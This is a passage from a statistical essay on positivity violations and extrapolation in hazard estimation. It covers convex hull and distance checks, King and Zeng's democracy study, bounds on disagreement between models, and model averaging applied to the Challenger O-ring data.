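Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, state the positivity condition for medical treatments and require the probability to be at least some fixed ε > 0, which is slightly stricter than requiring it to be above zero. Without positivity, the quantity itself is undefined for some groups. A hazard rate describes units at risk, so if no unit of a certain kind can be at risk at x*, that kind has no hazard rate there.

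A value can be absent from the data because it cannot occur in the population (a structural violation of positivity) or because it could have occurred but by chance did not (a random violation). Structural violations are also called deterministic, theoretical or strict, and random ones stochastic, practical or near. *Positivity violations in marginal structural survival models with time-dependent confounding* (Spreafico, 2024) also uses "near violation" for values that do occur, but so rarely that estimates become unstable.

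The counts alone often cannot show which kind of violation has occurred. Zivich and colleagues give an example with 246 people in four groups, where all 15 people in one group took the treatment. Perhaps nobody in this group can go without it, or perhaps each person had a 1% chance of going without it and, by chance, none did. In the second case, the probability that all 15 would be treated is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. Choosing between the two explanations takes background knowledge about the treatment.

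The distinction determines whether more of the same data would help a hazard estimate. If one unit in 10,000 runs at level 4, a record of 30,000 units will include about three, and a larger record will include more. If nobody has built a unit that can run at level 6, no record of existing units will include one.

Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, argue that true structural violations of positivity are extremely rare. Their reason is that doctors sometimes prescribe a drug to patients who should not have it, and patients don't always follow instructions, so the probability of treatment is tiny but not zero. This argument is persuasive for medicines that already exist, but less so for temperatures that no equipment can reach or machines that nobody has made, because failing to follow instructions cannot produce either.

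A violation is easier to notice with some methods than with others. Weighting methods divide by the estimated probability of the observed treatment, so a zero stops the calculation and a very small probability gives a few units enormous weights. A regression model still produces an estimate, because its formula fills the gap. Zivich and colleagues show that a minor software setting can determine whether the violation is visible. They estimated the treatment probabilities with a random forest. When each final group in a tree had to contain at least ten people, the forest gave much the same probabilities as a logistic regression. With a minimum of five, it could return a probability of zero for the incomplete group, and the weighting failed.

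### Continuous covariates

A continuous covariate such as temperature takes any exact value with probability zero, so the condition has to refer to the density f, the probability per unit of the covariate near a point:

f(x* | z) > 0 for every z with f(z) > 0

A finite record still has no data at almost every exact temperature. Ring and Schomaker conclude that an analyst with continuous covariates must always interpolate or extrapolate, and that checking positivity means deciding how close a data point must be to count and how many such points are enough. The answers depend on the subject matter. A person 1.81 metres tall is a good guide to how someone 1.80 metres tall will fare in job interviews, but not to whether the shorter person can walk through a 1.80-metre door without bending.

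Researchers often fit a hazard model in one population and apply it to another. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) requires that every combination of covariate values that can occur in the new population could also occur in the old one. In one of its examples of a violation, the old data come from a hospital that never treated a certain type of tumour, so the model has no coefficient for that type and cannot make a prediction. In another, the old data include only adults. The model will still produce a prediction for a 16-year-old, but the accuracy of that prediction depends on the assumed effect of age.

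The wording of a question can also create a positivity violation. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2023) discusses a study of what would happen if every lung operation were 15 minutes shorter. The shortest operations would then be shorter than any in the data. Asking what the hazard would be if every unit in the invented record ran one level higher has the same problem, because units at level 3 would move to level 4, which was never observed. The paper's remedy is to restrict the question to changes that stay inside the observed range, which here means asking only about units at levels 1 and 2.

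### Coverage at each time

The hazard at time t is a rate among units that are still at risk at t. To estimate it without assuming how the hazard changes over time, an analyst needs

Pr(T ≥ t and C ≥ t | X = x*) > 0

where T is the time of failure and C the time of censoring. Frauen, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Survival Learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects from Time-to-Event Data*, split this into two requirements. Some units must survive long enough (survival overlap), and some must stay under observation long enough (censoring overlap). Both come on top of the usual requirement that the covariate value occurs at all.

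When follow-up is short, no units are under observation at later times, so censoring overlap fails there however large the total exposure. High hazards leave few survivors to observe at later times. If the log-linear estimate of 1,024 failures per 1,000 unit-years at level 10 were correct, about 60 of 10,000 units would remain after five years. Even a direct test at level 10 would then provide little information about the hazard in year six.

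Coverage is harder to maintain when the covariate can change over time. *Estimation of treatment effects in presence of differential use* (2026) considers trials in which patients may start taking other medicines after they join. An analyst who wants the effect of the trial drug alone needs patients who have taken only that drug throughout. This group can shrink until nobody is left, even while the trial still has many participants. The analyst should therefore count the units near the target value that are still at risk at each time.

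### The convex hull test

With several covariates, checking each one separately is not enough. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) made a joint check practical for social scientists, who often use ten or more covariates. The check uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data points. For two covariates, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points on a graph. King and Zeng call an estimate inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation.

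Finding the hull's boundary is slow, because the number of flat faces can grow as n^(k/2) for n data points and k covariates. With 1,000 points and ten covariates that is on the order of 10¹⁵ faces. King and Zeng avoid the boundary altogether. A target is inside the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the data points, so it is enough to look for weights γ₁, …, γₙ that satisfy

γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ = x*

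γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ = 1, with every γᵢ ≥ 0

This is a linear programme, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Software for such problems first looks for any solution that meets the constraints. King and Zeng set the function to zero, so this first stage alone gives the answer. It takes seconds even with a very large number of covariates.

A small example can be worked by hand. Suppose units have run at four combinations of temperature and voltage, both on a scale from 0 to 3: (0,0), (2,1), (1,2) and (3,3). The target is (3,0), a hot unit at low voltage. Each coordinate lies within its own observed range. The weights would have to satisfy

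temperature: 2γ₂ + γ₃ + 3γ₄ = 3

voltage: γ₂ + 2γ₃ + 3γ₄ = 0

Because no weight can be negative, the voltage equation holds only if γ₂, γ₃ and γ₄ are zero. The temperature equation then becomes 0 = 3, so there is no solution and the target is outside the hull. The point (1.5, 1.5) is inside because it is halfway between (0,0) and (3,3).

The hull has an area of 3, while the square formed by the two separate ranges has an area of 9, so two thirds of the combinations within both ranges are extrapolations. Whenever a target is outside the hull, it lies beyond every data point in some direction. Here that direction is temperature minus voltage, which is at most 1 in the data and 3 at the target. The data therefore lack units that run much hotter than expected at their voltage. If low voltage causes a separate fault in hot units, the record would not show it, even though the target may look safe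 because (3,3) has the same temperature and a higher voltage.

For the invented record the test is trivial. Every level is 3 or lower, so no weighted average can reach 6.

### Gower distance

The hull test gives only a yes or no. To measure how far a target is from the data, King and Zeng use a version of the Gower distance, the average difference between two points across covariates, each measured as a share of that covariate's range:

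G(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ |x_k − y_k| / r_k

Here K is the number of covariates and r_k is the range of covariate k, its highest observed value minus its lowest. A distance of 0.3 means that the two points differ by an average of 30% of each covariate's range.

In the temperature and voltage example, the target (3,0) is 0.33 from (2,1), 0.5 from both (0,0) and (3,3), and 0.67 from (1,2). In the invented record, the target level 6 is (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5 from level 3, so it lies beyond the edge of the data by 1.5 times their range.

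As a rule of thumb for which data points count as near, King and Zeng suggest those within one geometric variability of the target. They describe this quantity as roughly the average distance between all pairs of data points. They also say that it generalises the ordinary variance, which implies half the average:

GV = (1/2n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ G(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For the four points, GV is 0.21, so none of them is near the target. Without the factor of one half, the limit would be 0.42 and (2,1) would count as near. King and Zeng advise down-weighting or even discarding data beyond the limit, unless the analyst is certain of the model.

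For the invented record, GV is 0.22, so the distance from level 6 to the nearest data is almost seven times the limit. Level 2.5 also fails, because it is 0.25 from both level 2 and level 3, though few engineers would worry about that gap. The rule suits records with many scattered points better than tests at a few fixed settings.

Distances also depend on the scale of the covariate. Level 6 lies 1.5 times the observed range beyond level 3 on the original scale, but only 0.63 times on a logarithmic scale. With one covariate, changing the scale in this way never moves a target into or out of the hull, but adding terms to the model can. If the square of the level is a second covariate, level 2.5 becomes the point (2.5, 6.25), which lies just outside the triangle formed by (1,1), (2,4) and (3,9). King and Zeng therefore advise against including squares and products in the test unless the analyst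 knows that they belong in the model.

### Most questions about democracy were extrapolations

King and Zeng tried both checks on one of the most studied questions in political science, the effect of democracy. They used data from the State Failure Task Force, in which each row describes one country in one year. The covariates were the type of government, trade openness, infant mortality, the share of the population in the military, population density and the effectiveness of the legislature. For each row, they changed the type of government, kept the other covariates the same, and checked whether the new point was inside the hull.

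Most people would know the answer in the first four cases. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in the same year were both outside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990, just after it became a democracy, and Hungary as a full democracy in 1989, just before it became one, were both inside. The distances were consistent with this. About a quarter of all country-years were within 0.1 of the Hungarian case, and essentially none were that close to the Saudi one.

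King and Zeng then changed every autocracy to a full democracy and every full democracy to an autocracy, which gave 5,814 country-years. Only 28.4% of these were inside the hull. The table shows the results for each change and for two milder changes involving partial democracies. "Nearby" means within a Gower distance of 0.1, which is close to the data set's geometric variability of 0.1176.

| Change | Country-years | Inside the hull | Data nearby, average over all cases | Data nearby, average over cases inside the hull |
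| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% | 8.2% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% | 14.7% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% | 6.0% |

The smaller change is easier to study in both directions. An autocracy that becomes a partial democracy is more than three times as likely to be inside the hull as one that becomes a full democracy. But even inside the hull, only 6% to 15% of the data are nearby on average, so a data set with thousands of rows may contain only a few hundred relevant to a given case.

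Neither check uses the outcome, so the same percentages would apply to any study with the same covariates and country-years, whether it examined wars, economic growth or the hazard of a coup. King and Zeng looked for other studies with similar covariates and stopped after finding 20. They inferred that many results in the field probably depend more on the choice of model than on the data, though they acknowledged that each study would need its own check.

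### Are the tests too severe?

King and Zeng's companion paper, *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), applied the tests to a well-known study of United Nations peacebuilding by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis. King and Zeng found that the study's central causal claim relied on cases too far from the data. Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides replied in 2008 that the tests were too severe. In their simulations, they drew a treated group and a control group from the same distribution, so the two were comparable by design. The hull test still classed many cases as extrapolation, and the number rose with more covariates or a smaller sample. They proposed counting a case as extrapolation only if it lay outside the population support, meaning the values that could occur in the population, whether or not they occur in the sample.

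King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, answered that analysts almost never know the population support. In their example, a covariate is observed only at 0, 1 and 3. If the analyst assumes a Poisson distribution, which gives every whole number from 0 upwards a positive probability, 200 is inside the support. Under a normal distribution, every real number is inside the support, so nothing would count as extrapolation.

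They also reran the simulations and measured the distance from each case to its nearest match in the other group. This distance grew with the number of covariates and shrank with sample size, as expected from the hull test. Ten covariates with ten categories each make 10¹⁰ combinations, far more than a thousand observations can cover.

For hazard estimates, King and Zeng's position is stronger, because an analyst who declares level 6 part of the population support only adds another assumption that can't be tested against the record. The objection does become stronger as the number of covariates grows, however. Sambanis and Michaelides cited a theorem by Elekes that the hull of n points inside a k-dimensional ball fills at most n/2^k of the ball's volume. This holds because every point in the hull also lies in at least one of n smaller balls, each with a diameter running from the centre of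 the large ball to one of the data points. Each smaller ball has at most half the radius of the large one, and so at most 1/2^k of its volume.

King and Zeng point out that for 500 points and two covariates the theorem gives an upper bound of 125 on a probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. They add that the theorem concerns new points from anywhere in a bounded space, while they create their own by changing one value in an observed row. Both points are fair for a study with half a dozen covariates. But with 1,000 data points the hull fills at most 0.1% of the ball for 20 covariates, and at most about a millionth for 30. Machine-learning researchers later found that in collections of images almost every new picture lies outside the hull of the training pictures, yet image classifiers often label such pictures correctly.

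With dozens of covariates, almost every target fails the hull test, even those very close to many data points, so a failure carries little information. An irrelevant covariate can push a target outside the hull without making the estimate any worse. It therefore makes sense to run the test on only the few covariates known to affect the hazard, and to report the target's distance from the data beside the result. King and Zeng accept that the test is only as good as the list of covariates, which they say the analyst must settle beforehand.

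### Other measures of coverage

Leverage is the oldest alternative. In a linear regression with one covariate, the leverage of a target is

1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The expression for leverage has the same structure as the standard error of the log hazard in the log-linear model. Analysts usually compare the target's leverage with the highest leverage among the data points. With several covariates, leverage accounts for their correlations. In the temperature and voltage example, it is 0.75 for each of the four data points and 4.75 for the target, so the unusual combination stands out. The Gower distance is less sensitive here because the target is no farther from (2,1) than (2,1) is from (1,2). The weakness of leverage is that it measures distance from the average, so a target in the middle of a large gap in the data has low leverage.

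Ring and Schomaker propose counting effective data points. A data point at the target counts as 1, and those farther away count as less, following a bell-shaped curve. The analyst sets the curve's width by choosing the distance at which a data point counts as half. Ideally, knowledge of the subject guides that choice. Otherwise, they suggest half a standard deviation for the covariate being changed in the question and one standard deviation for the others. In the invented record, half a standard deviation is 0.41 levels. The table applies the measure to unit-years instead of data points, and its leverage calculation treats each level as one data point.

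| Target level | Inside the hull | Gower distance to nearest data | Leverage, relative to the highest in the record | Effective exposure (unit-years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | yes | 0.25 | 0.55 | 7,072 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 1 | 10,156 |
| 4 | no | 0.5 | 2.8 | 156 |
| 5 | no | 1.0 | 5.8 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | no | 1.5 | 10 | practically 0 |

Doubling the width would raise the effective exposure at level 4 from 156 to about 3,700 unit-years, so whether the record supports an estimate there depends on how smooth the analyst believes the hazard is. At level 6, the effective exposure would still be less than one unit-year.

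Environmental scientists who predict soil or vegetation from scattered field samples use a related measure, the area of applicability. It compares the target's distance from the nearest training point with the distances that arose in cross-validation, where the analyst repeatedly leaves out part of the data and predicts it from the rest. Covariates that matter more to the model get more weight in the distance. The cross-validation error estimates don't apply to targets beyond the largest distance it covered. If an analyst left out one level of the invented record at a time, each would be one step from its nearest neighbour, so level 4 would be just inside the area of applicability and levels 5 and 6 would be outside.

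For a binary treatment, searching for uncovered subgroups can be more informative than calculating a distance. *PoRT* (positivity regression trees) splits the sample by one covariate at a time, then by pairs and larger sets, and flags subgroups in which almost everyone or almost nobody received the treatment. It describes each subgroup in terms such as "patients over 70 with diabetes", so a specialist can judge whether the lack of coverage is structural or accidental. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) illustrates the method with a study of childhood exposure to violence, in which PoRT found no violations.

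Many medical researchers instead estimate a propensity score, the probability of treatment given the covariates, and look for values close to 0 or 1. King and Zeng object that this is circular. The score comes from a model, and researchers usually check the model by seeing whether treated and untreated units with the same score have similar covariates. Where the two groups don't overlap, their covariates can't be similar, even if the model is correct. The analyst would have to remove those regions before checking the score, but needs the score to find them.

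### Acting on the result

An estimate can be accurate even when the data fail a coverage test. In one of Ring and Schomaker's simulations, the treatment values of two groups barely overlapped, and support was poor everywhere by their measure. A regression model still came close to the truth because its assumed shape happened to suit the simulated data, while a more flexible method did badly. In a real study, the analyst would not know which of the two to believe. King and Zeng prove that models that fit equally well can disagree more the farther the target is from the data, so a failed test is a reason to measure that disagreement.

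A structural positivity violation can also be a reason to change the question. Zivich and colleagues list three options: narrow the population, estimate a different quantity, or accept a model's assumptions about the missing part. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, take the third option, using a mathematical model built from outside evidence. An analyst who needs an estimate for level 6 cannot narrow the population, so they have to state assumptions or find new data.

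A target can be inside the convex hull even when there is little data near it, because a single observation can enlarge the hull. Suppose one unit runs at level 6 for one day without failing. Levels 4, 5 and 6 are now inside the hull. Even at the log-linear estimate of 64 failures per 1,000 unit-years, the chance of a failure on that day would have been about 1 in 5,700, so the new observation provides almost no information about the hazard. King and Zeng assume that the analyst has already removed outliers, and they recommend the distance check to guard against gaps inside the hull. A hazard analyst should also report the exposure near the target.

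The tests also cannot detect differences in variables left out of the list of covariates. Meijerink and colleagues describe a model that predicts complications of radiotherapy but leaves out smoking. If fewer of the new patients smoke, the model will overestimate their risk, even if they are all well inside the hull. If some units in the new population are still under the old conditions, the analyst can compare their predicted and actual outcomes. Meijerink and colleagues do this with synthetic data on 207 patients who received the older form of radiotherapy after a newer one became available. The average difference was 0.0, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. They warn that this result supports the model but does not prove it right for the 93 patients who received the new therapy, because doctors had selected those patients for being different.

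## Comparing models that fit equally well: the Challenger launch

Once the coverage tests show that a target is outside the data, the analyst needs to know how much the estimate there depends on the choice of model. Most people fit several models and compare the answers. King and Zeng accept this practice, but they point out that analysts usually vary what is convenient, such as the control variables, and keep the same functional form. Six log-linear models can agree closely at level 6 and all be wrong in the same direction. King and Zeng therefore looked for a limit on how much any two reasonably smooth models can disagree, including models nobody has fitted.

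### How far apart two models can be

Let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the log hazards of two models at level x, and let c be a central point of the data, where the models fit about equally well. The proof also assumes a Lipschitz condition, which means that everywhere between the data and the target, g₁ changes by at most L₁ per unit of x and g₂ by at most L₂, for some finite L₁ and L₂.

1. Add and subtract each model's value at the centre, which changes nothing:

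   g₁(x*) − g₂(x*) = [g₁(x*) − g₁(c)] − [g₂(x*) − g₂(c)] + [g₁(c) − g₂(c)]

2. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts:

   |g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)| ≤ |g₁(x*) − g₁(c)| + |g₂(x*) − g₂(c)| + |g₁(c) − g₂(c)|

3. The slope limits cap the first part at L₁ × |x* − c| and the second at L₂ × |x* − c|.

4. The third part is close to zero, because the models nearly agree at the centre. This leaves, approximately,

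   |g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x* − c|

The largest possible disagreement therefore grows in proportion to the distance from the data. On the log scale, a difference is the logarithm of a ratio, so the ratio between the two hazards can grow exponentially with that distance.

In the invented record the centre is level 2, four levels below the target. Suppose that neither model's hazard can more than double, or fall by more than half, from one level to the next. Both slope limits are then log 2, so the log hazards at level 6 differ by at most 2 × 4 × log 2 = log 256. If both models give 4 failures per 1,000 unit-years at level 2, one hazard could double at every level to reach 64 while the other halved to 0.25, a 256-fold difference.

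The halving curve would not fit the record, because it gives 2 at level 3, where the rate was 8. King and Zeng also allow c to be the centre of a large cluster of data near the target. The limit is 64-fold when measured from level 3, where any acceptable model must give about 8.

Both figures are upper bounds, and two real models can disagree by less. The log-linear, power-law and straight-line fits all stay within the slope limit between levels 2 and 6, and their estimates at level 6 differ only fourfold. The spline and the log-linear model give the same estimate there. The bound also assumes that the slope limit holds in the region without data. The 256 would become 65,536 if the hazard could quadruple at each step, and there would be no bound if the hazard could jump at a threshold.

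### Why the record cannot choose between them

According to King and Zeng, looking harder for the right model is futile without better data, better theory or a different question.

Philosophers know the underlying difficulty as the curve-fitting problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so the points alone cannot single one out. Scientists usually prefer a simple curve, and for predictions inside the data there is a good argument for doing so. A curve with many adjustable parameters bends to follow the random errors in the record, and those errors will be different next time. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) puts a number on this trade-off:

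AIC = 2k − 2 log L

Here k is the number of parameters, L is the highest likelihood the model can reach on the record, and a lower score is better. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought the criterion to philosophers' attention in 1994. They argued that it estimates predictive accuracy, which is how well the fitted model would predict new data from the same source on average. This explains why simplicity can matter to someone who cares only about prediction.

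AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same source, which for the invented record means another 10,000 unit-years at each of levels 1, 2 and 3. The three simple fits have two parameters each, so their AIC scores differ only by their deviances, and the log-linear model scores better than the other two by 0.9 and 1.5 points. That is weak evidence that it would do best on a second record from those levels, and no evidence about level 6. Forster wrote in 2000 that extrapolation errors differ in kind from the errors that standard methods of model selection address.

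Cross-validation, which scores each model on data hidden from the fit, has a similar limit. Hiding units at random only tests prediction at levels 1 to 3. Hiding all of level 3 tests extrapolation better. From levels 1 and 2, the log-linear model predicts 80 failures at level 3, while the power law and the straight line (which coincide when there are only two levels) predict 60. The observed count was 80, which favours the log-linear model, but after allowing for chance in all three counts, the gap of 20 is only about 1 to 1.3 standard errors. The test also extrapolates only one step, while the target is three steps away.

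Searching for the best model also makes the chosen model look better than it is. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) cites simulations by Adams in which the outcome was unrelated to any of the predictors. The average p-value should have been 0.5, but every strategy that used either of two standard methods to select variables produced an average below 0.01.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of the problem in 1955 with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

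One grue-like hazard curve doubles with each level up to 3 and then stays at 8. It has the same likelihood as the log-linear curve on any data from levels 1 to 3. If the kink is fixed at level 3 in advance, it also has the same number of parameters, so the two curves have the same AIC. Goodman's answer was to prefer terms with a long history of successful predictions, such as "green". That helps with emeralds because "grue" is contrived, but hazards that level off or jump at a threshold are ordinary, and an analyst needs subject knowledge to rule them out.

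### The flights before Challenger

Statisticians have tried many of these ideas on one small data set. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators traced the accident to a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas in. The forecast for that morning was 31°F. The 23 earlier flights with data had launched at temperatures from 53 to 81°F, so the forecast was 22 degrees below the coldest of them, a gap equal to 0.79 of the observed range.

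*The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999) lists the damage to the six primary O-rings on each flight. The goal is to estimate the probability of damage per ring per launch, a hazard rate measured over launches instead of years.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, debated whether to go ahead. One argument, as two of the company's staff later reconstructed it, was based only on the seven flights with damage. Two rings were damaged at 53°F and two at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. But this left out the 16 flights without damage, all of which had launched at 66°F or above. Across all 23 flights, damage occurred on all four launched below 65°F and on only 3 of the 19 warmer ones. Leaving out the undamaged flights is similar to dropping censored units from a hazard estimate.

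The usual model for such data is logistic regression, which makes the log odds of damage a straight line in temperature t. Simonoff's fit to all 23 flights is

log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

Each degree colder multiplies the odds by about 1.12. At 31°F the log-odds are 1.50, so p is 0.82. The standard errors give a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.99, which is very wide even though it assumes the logistic shape is correct.

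One flight launched at 75°F, where the model gives each ring a 3% chance of damage, yet two of its six rings were damaged. Simonoff notes that hot gas had blown past those two rings without burning them, while the damaged rings on every other flight had burned. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the flight out, and doing so raises the estimate at 31°F to 0.96. Simonoff also tried removing two flights at 70°F that had one damaged ring each, and remarked that this did not change things very much.

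Textbooks report different O-ring damage counts. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares two published versions, which probably count slightly different things, and fits the same model to both.

| Logistic fit | Estimate at 53°F | Estimate at 31°F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 23 flights | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Without the outlying flight at 75°F | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Also without the two damaged flights at 70°F | 0.39 | 0.997 |
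| All 23 flights, other published counts | 0.55 | 0.993 |

Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, the last column looks more stable than it is. Between the first and third rows, the odds of damage rise 1.8-fold at 53°F and 68-fold at 31°F. All four fits use the same functional form, so these differences come entirely from decisions about the data.

For a damaged primary ring to destroy a shuttle, gas also had to get past it and past the secondary ring behind it. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published an analysis that combined the chances of these events, using only data available on the night before the launch. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F, which is inside the observed range, would have reduced it to about 2%.

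### Other curves through the same flights

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley tested alternative models before choosing the logistic one. Their distribution for the probability of O-ring erosion at 31°F had a mean of 0.88 and a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1. Draper calculates that this is as much information as about three joints observed at 31°F would have provided, which seems too much because no joints had been observed at that temperature.

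Michael Lavine had made a similar criticism in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991; see also the comment by Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal, 1991, in the same journal). As Draper describes it, Lavine replaced the logistic curve with others that fit the flights about as well and got different estimates at 31°F. He then dropped the formulas and assumed little more than that rings fail independently and that cold never makes damage less likely. Under these assumptions, every probability of ring damage at 31°F from 0.33 to 1 fits the data equally well. The lower end comes from the flight at 53°F, where two of the six rings were damaged, so it depends heavily on a single launch.

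Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley set out to show that the risk was unacceptable, and a wider range does not weaken that conclusion. Draper finds that allowing for other models puts even more of the probability above any acceptable level of risk.

Draper's own comparison uses six models. Three of them differ only in the link function, the formula that turns a straight line in temperature into a probability. The logit gives the logistic curve, and the probit uses the normal distribution. The complementary log-log link is

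p = 1 − exp(−exp(a + bt))

This is the chance of failure during one launch if the cumulative hazard is log-linear in temperature, so the model has the same log-linear form as the one for the invented record. The other three models differ in their terms: one adds the pressure at which crews tested the joints for leaks, one adds the square of the temperature, and one has no temperature effect, which is what some people in the launch discussion believed was true.

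| Model | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F | Variance | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complementary log-log | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.28 |
| Logit | 0.90 | 0.023 | 0.29 |
| Probit | 0.85 | 0.033 | 0.30 |
| Logit with leak-test pressure | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Logit with squared temperature | 0.54 | 0.204 | 0.06 |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

The curves with a temperature effect are almost indistinguishable on Draper's graph between 53 and 81°F, but at 31°F their means range from 0.54 to 0.97.

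All five of those curves made erosion more likely than not, so the launch decision did not depend on choosing between them. Only the model without a temperature effect implied that the launch was no riskier than usual, and the data from earlier flights were enough to discredit that model. In *Pessimistic Outlook with an Optimistic Outlook*, a 2008 editorial in a statistics journal, Xuming He calls the right decision uncontroversial.

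The editorial introduces a debate over a harder question, whether a decision maker's pessimism or optimism should determine the choice of curve beyond the data. Some of the statisticians in the debate suggested other ways to define pessimism. Others, including McCullagh and Bernardo, objected that a decision needs a loss function (a statement of how bad each kind of error would be) that is separate from the model. This objection seems right. Someone who makes the curve steeper because a failure would be terrible has mixed up how likely the failure is with how much it matters, and nobody can check the two separately afterwards. The editorial also includes an example from its writer's own finances. The mortgage crisis was outside the range of past data, and he was an optimist who kept his shares in the lender Countrywide. Bank of America bought the company in 2008 for a small fraction of its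 peak value.

In *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) consider logistic regression and related models inherently deficient for this kind of forecast, and they propose using expert judgement more formally. Engineers supply a prior probability of damage and judge how the model's inputs change outside the sampled temperatures. The method then gives several probabilities, one for each assumed strength of the temperature effect. These probabilities still depend on what the engineers believe about rubber at 31°F, but the method makes those beliefs explicit.

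### Averaging the models

Someone who has to report one number may not want to pick a curve. Draper's solution is to average over all of them. If model i has weight wᵢ, and its estimate at the target has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, the average and its variance are

m = Σ wᵢmᵢ

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²

The first part of V is the within-model variance, the uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew which model was right. The second part is the between-model variance, which comes from uncertainty about which model is right. Using only one model sets the second part to zero.

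For Challenger the two parts are 0.0338 and 0.0135. The total, 0.0473, is more than twice the variance of the logit model alone. The average probability of erosion is still 0.88, but the 90% interval now runs from 0.33 to 1, and the information is equivalent to observing about one joint at 31°F. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) extends the comparison to 24 models, with a separate term for the variance due to the link function. It supports Draper's view that model uncertainty was much greater than people assumed at the time of the launch.

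The same calculation can be applied to the invented record. With equal prior weights, the log-linear, power-law and straight-line models get weights of 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23. At level 3, differences between the models account for only about 7% of the variance of the log hazard. At level 6, they account for about 80%, and the average hazard is 40 per 1,000 unit-years, which none of the three models predicts.

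The weights deserve more suspicion than the averages. Each one is proportional to the model's prior probability times the probability of the record under that model. Draper approximates the logarithm of the second factor, apart from a constant, by

log L − (k/2) log n + (k/2) log 2π

where n is the number of observations. Every term comes from the record or from the size of the model. A model therefore earns its weight inside the observed range, and the average then applies that weight at a target where the model has no record of success.

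The model with squared temperature has only 6% of the weight but accounts for about 43% of the total variance. It fits the flights about as well as the plain logit, and its weight is low almost entirely because of the penalty for one extra parameter. That penalty depends on n, which Draper takes to be 138, the number of joints. Because joints on the same flight share one temperature, n could arguably be 23, the number of flights, which would roughly double the model's weight to about 13%.

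More data from the same range can make the model average a worse guide to uncertainty. If the invented record had a hundred times the exposure and the same rates, the log-linear model would get more than 99.9% of the weight, and almost all the between-model variance at level 6 would disappear, even though none of the added data came from level 6. In the printed discussion of Draper's paper, David Spiegelhalter called this tendency for one model to get all the weight "sometimes disquieting" and suggested using a finer set of models as the sample grows.

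A finer set would not help with the grue-like curve that stays at 8 above level 3. If this curve and the log-linear curve start with equal prior weights, their weights stay equal however much data arrives from levels 1 to 3, and the average at level 6 settles at 36. If the analyst had instead given the grue-like curve three times the prior weight of the other, the average would settle at 22, and data from levels 1 to 3 could not show which average is more accurate.

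Draper acknowledges that the choice of models matters. A model given zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the data show, so he recommends including plausible models that make different predictions at the target, which he calls staking out the corners of model space. He thinks there would still be something to report about Challenger however many models were added, because engineers had good reason to believe that cold made damage more likely.

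Draper's other example shows that even a careful average can miss by a lot. In 1980 a working group of 43 economists and energy experts ran ten models of the oil market under 12 scenarios. For 1986, the scenario they considered most typical gave an average price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper averaged over all the scenarios and models, using guesses for how likely each scenario was and how far a model might miss even if the scenario was right. This widened the 90% range to $20 to $92. About 40% of the variance came from the scenarios, 40% from the models and 20% from the remaining forecasting error. The actual price was still slightly below the 1st percentile. Draper's point was that anyone using the wider range would have hedged more, but the forecasts he averaged mostly showed prices rising.

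Every list of possibilities is incomplete. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives the example of financial models before 2008, which omitted the possibility of mortgage pools failing together across the country, rather than including it with a wide interval. It puts Challenger in the same class, on the grounds that the analysis gave too little prominence to how O-rings behave at temperatures outside the calibrated range. This is only partly fair, since the engineers did discuss the cold. Draper considers setting aside some probability for "other", but concludes that there is no way to know how much to set aside or what hazard to attach to it.

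### Checks against later survival data

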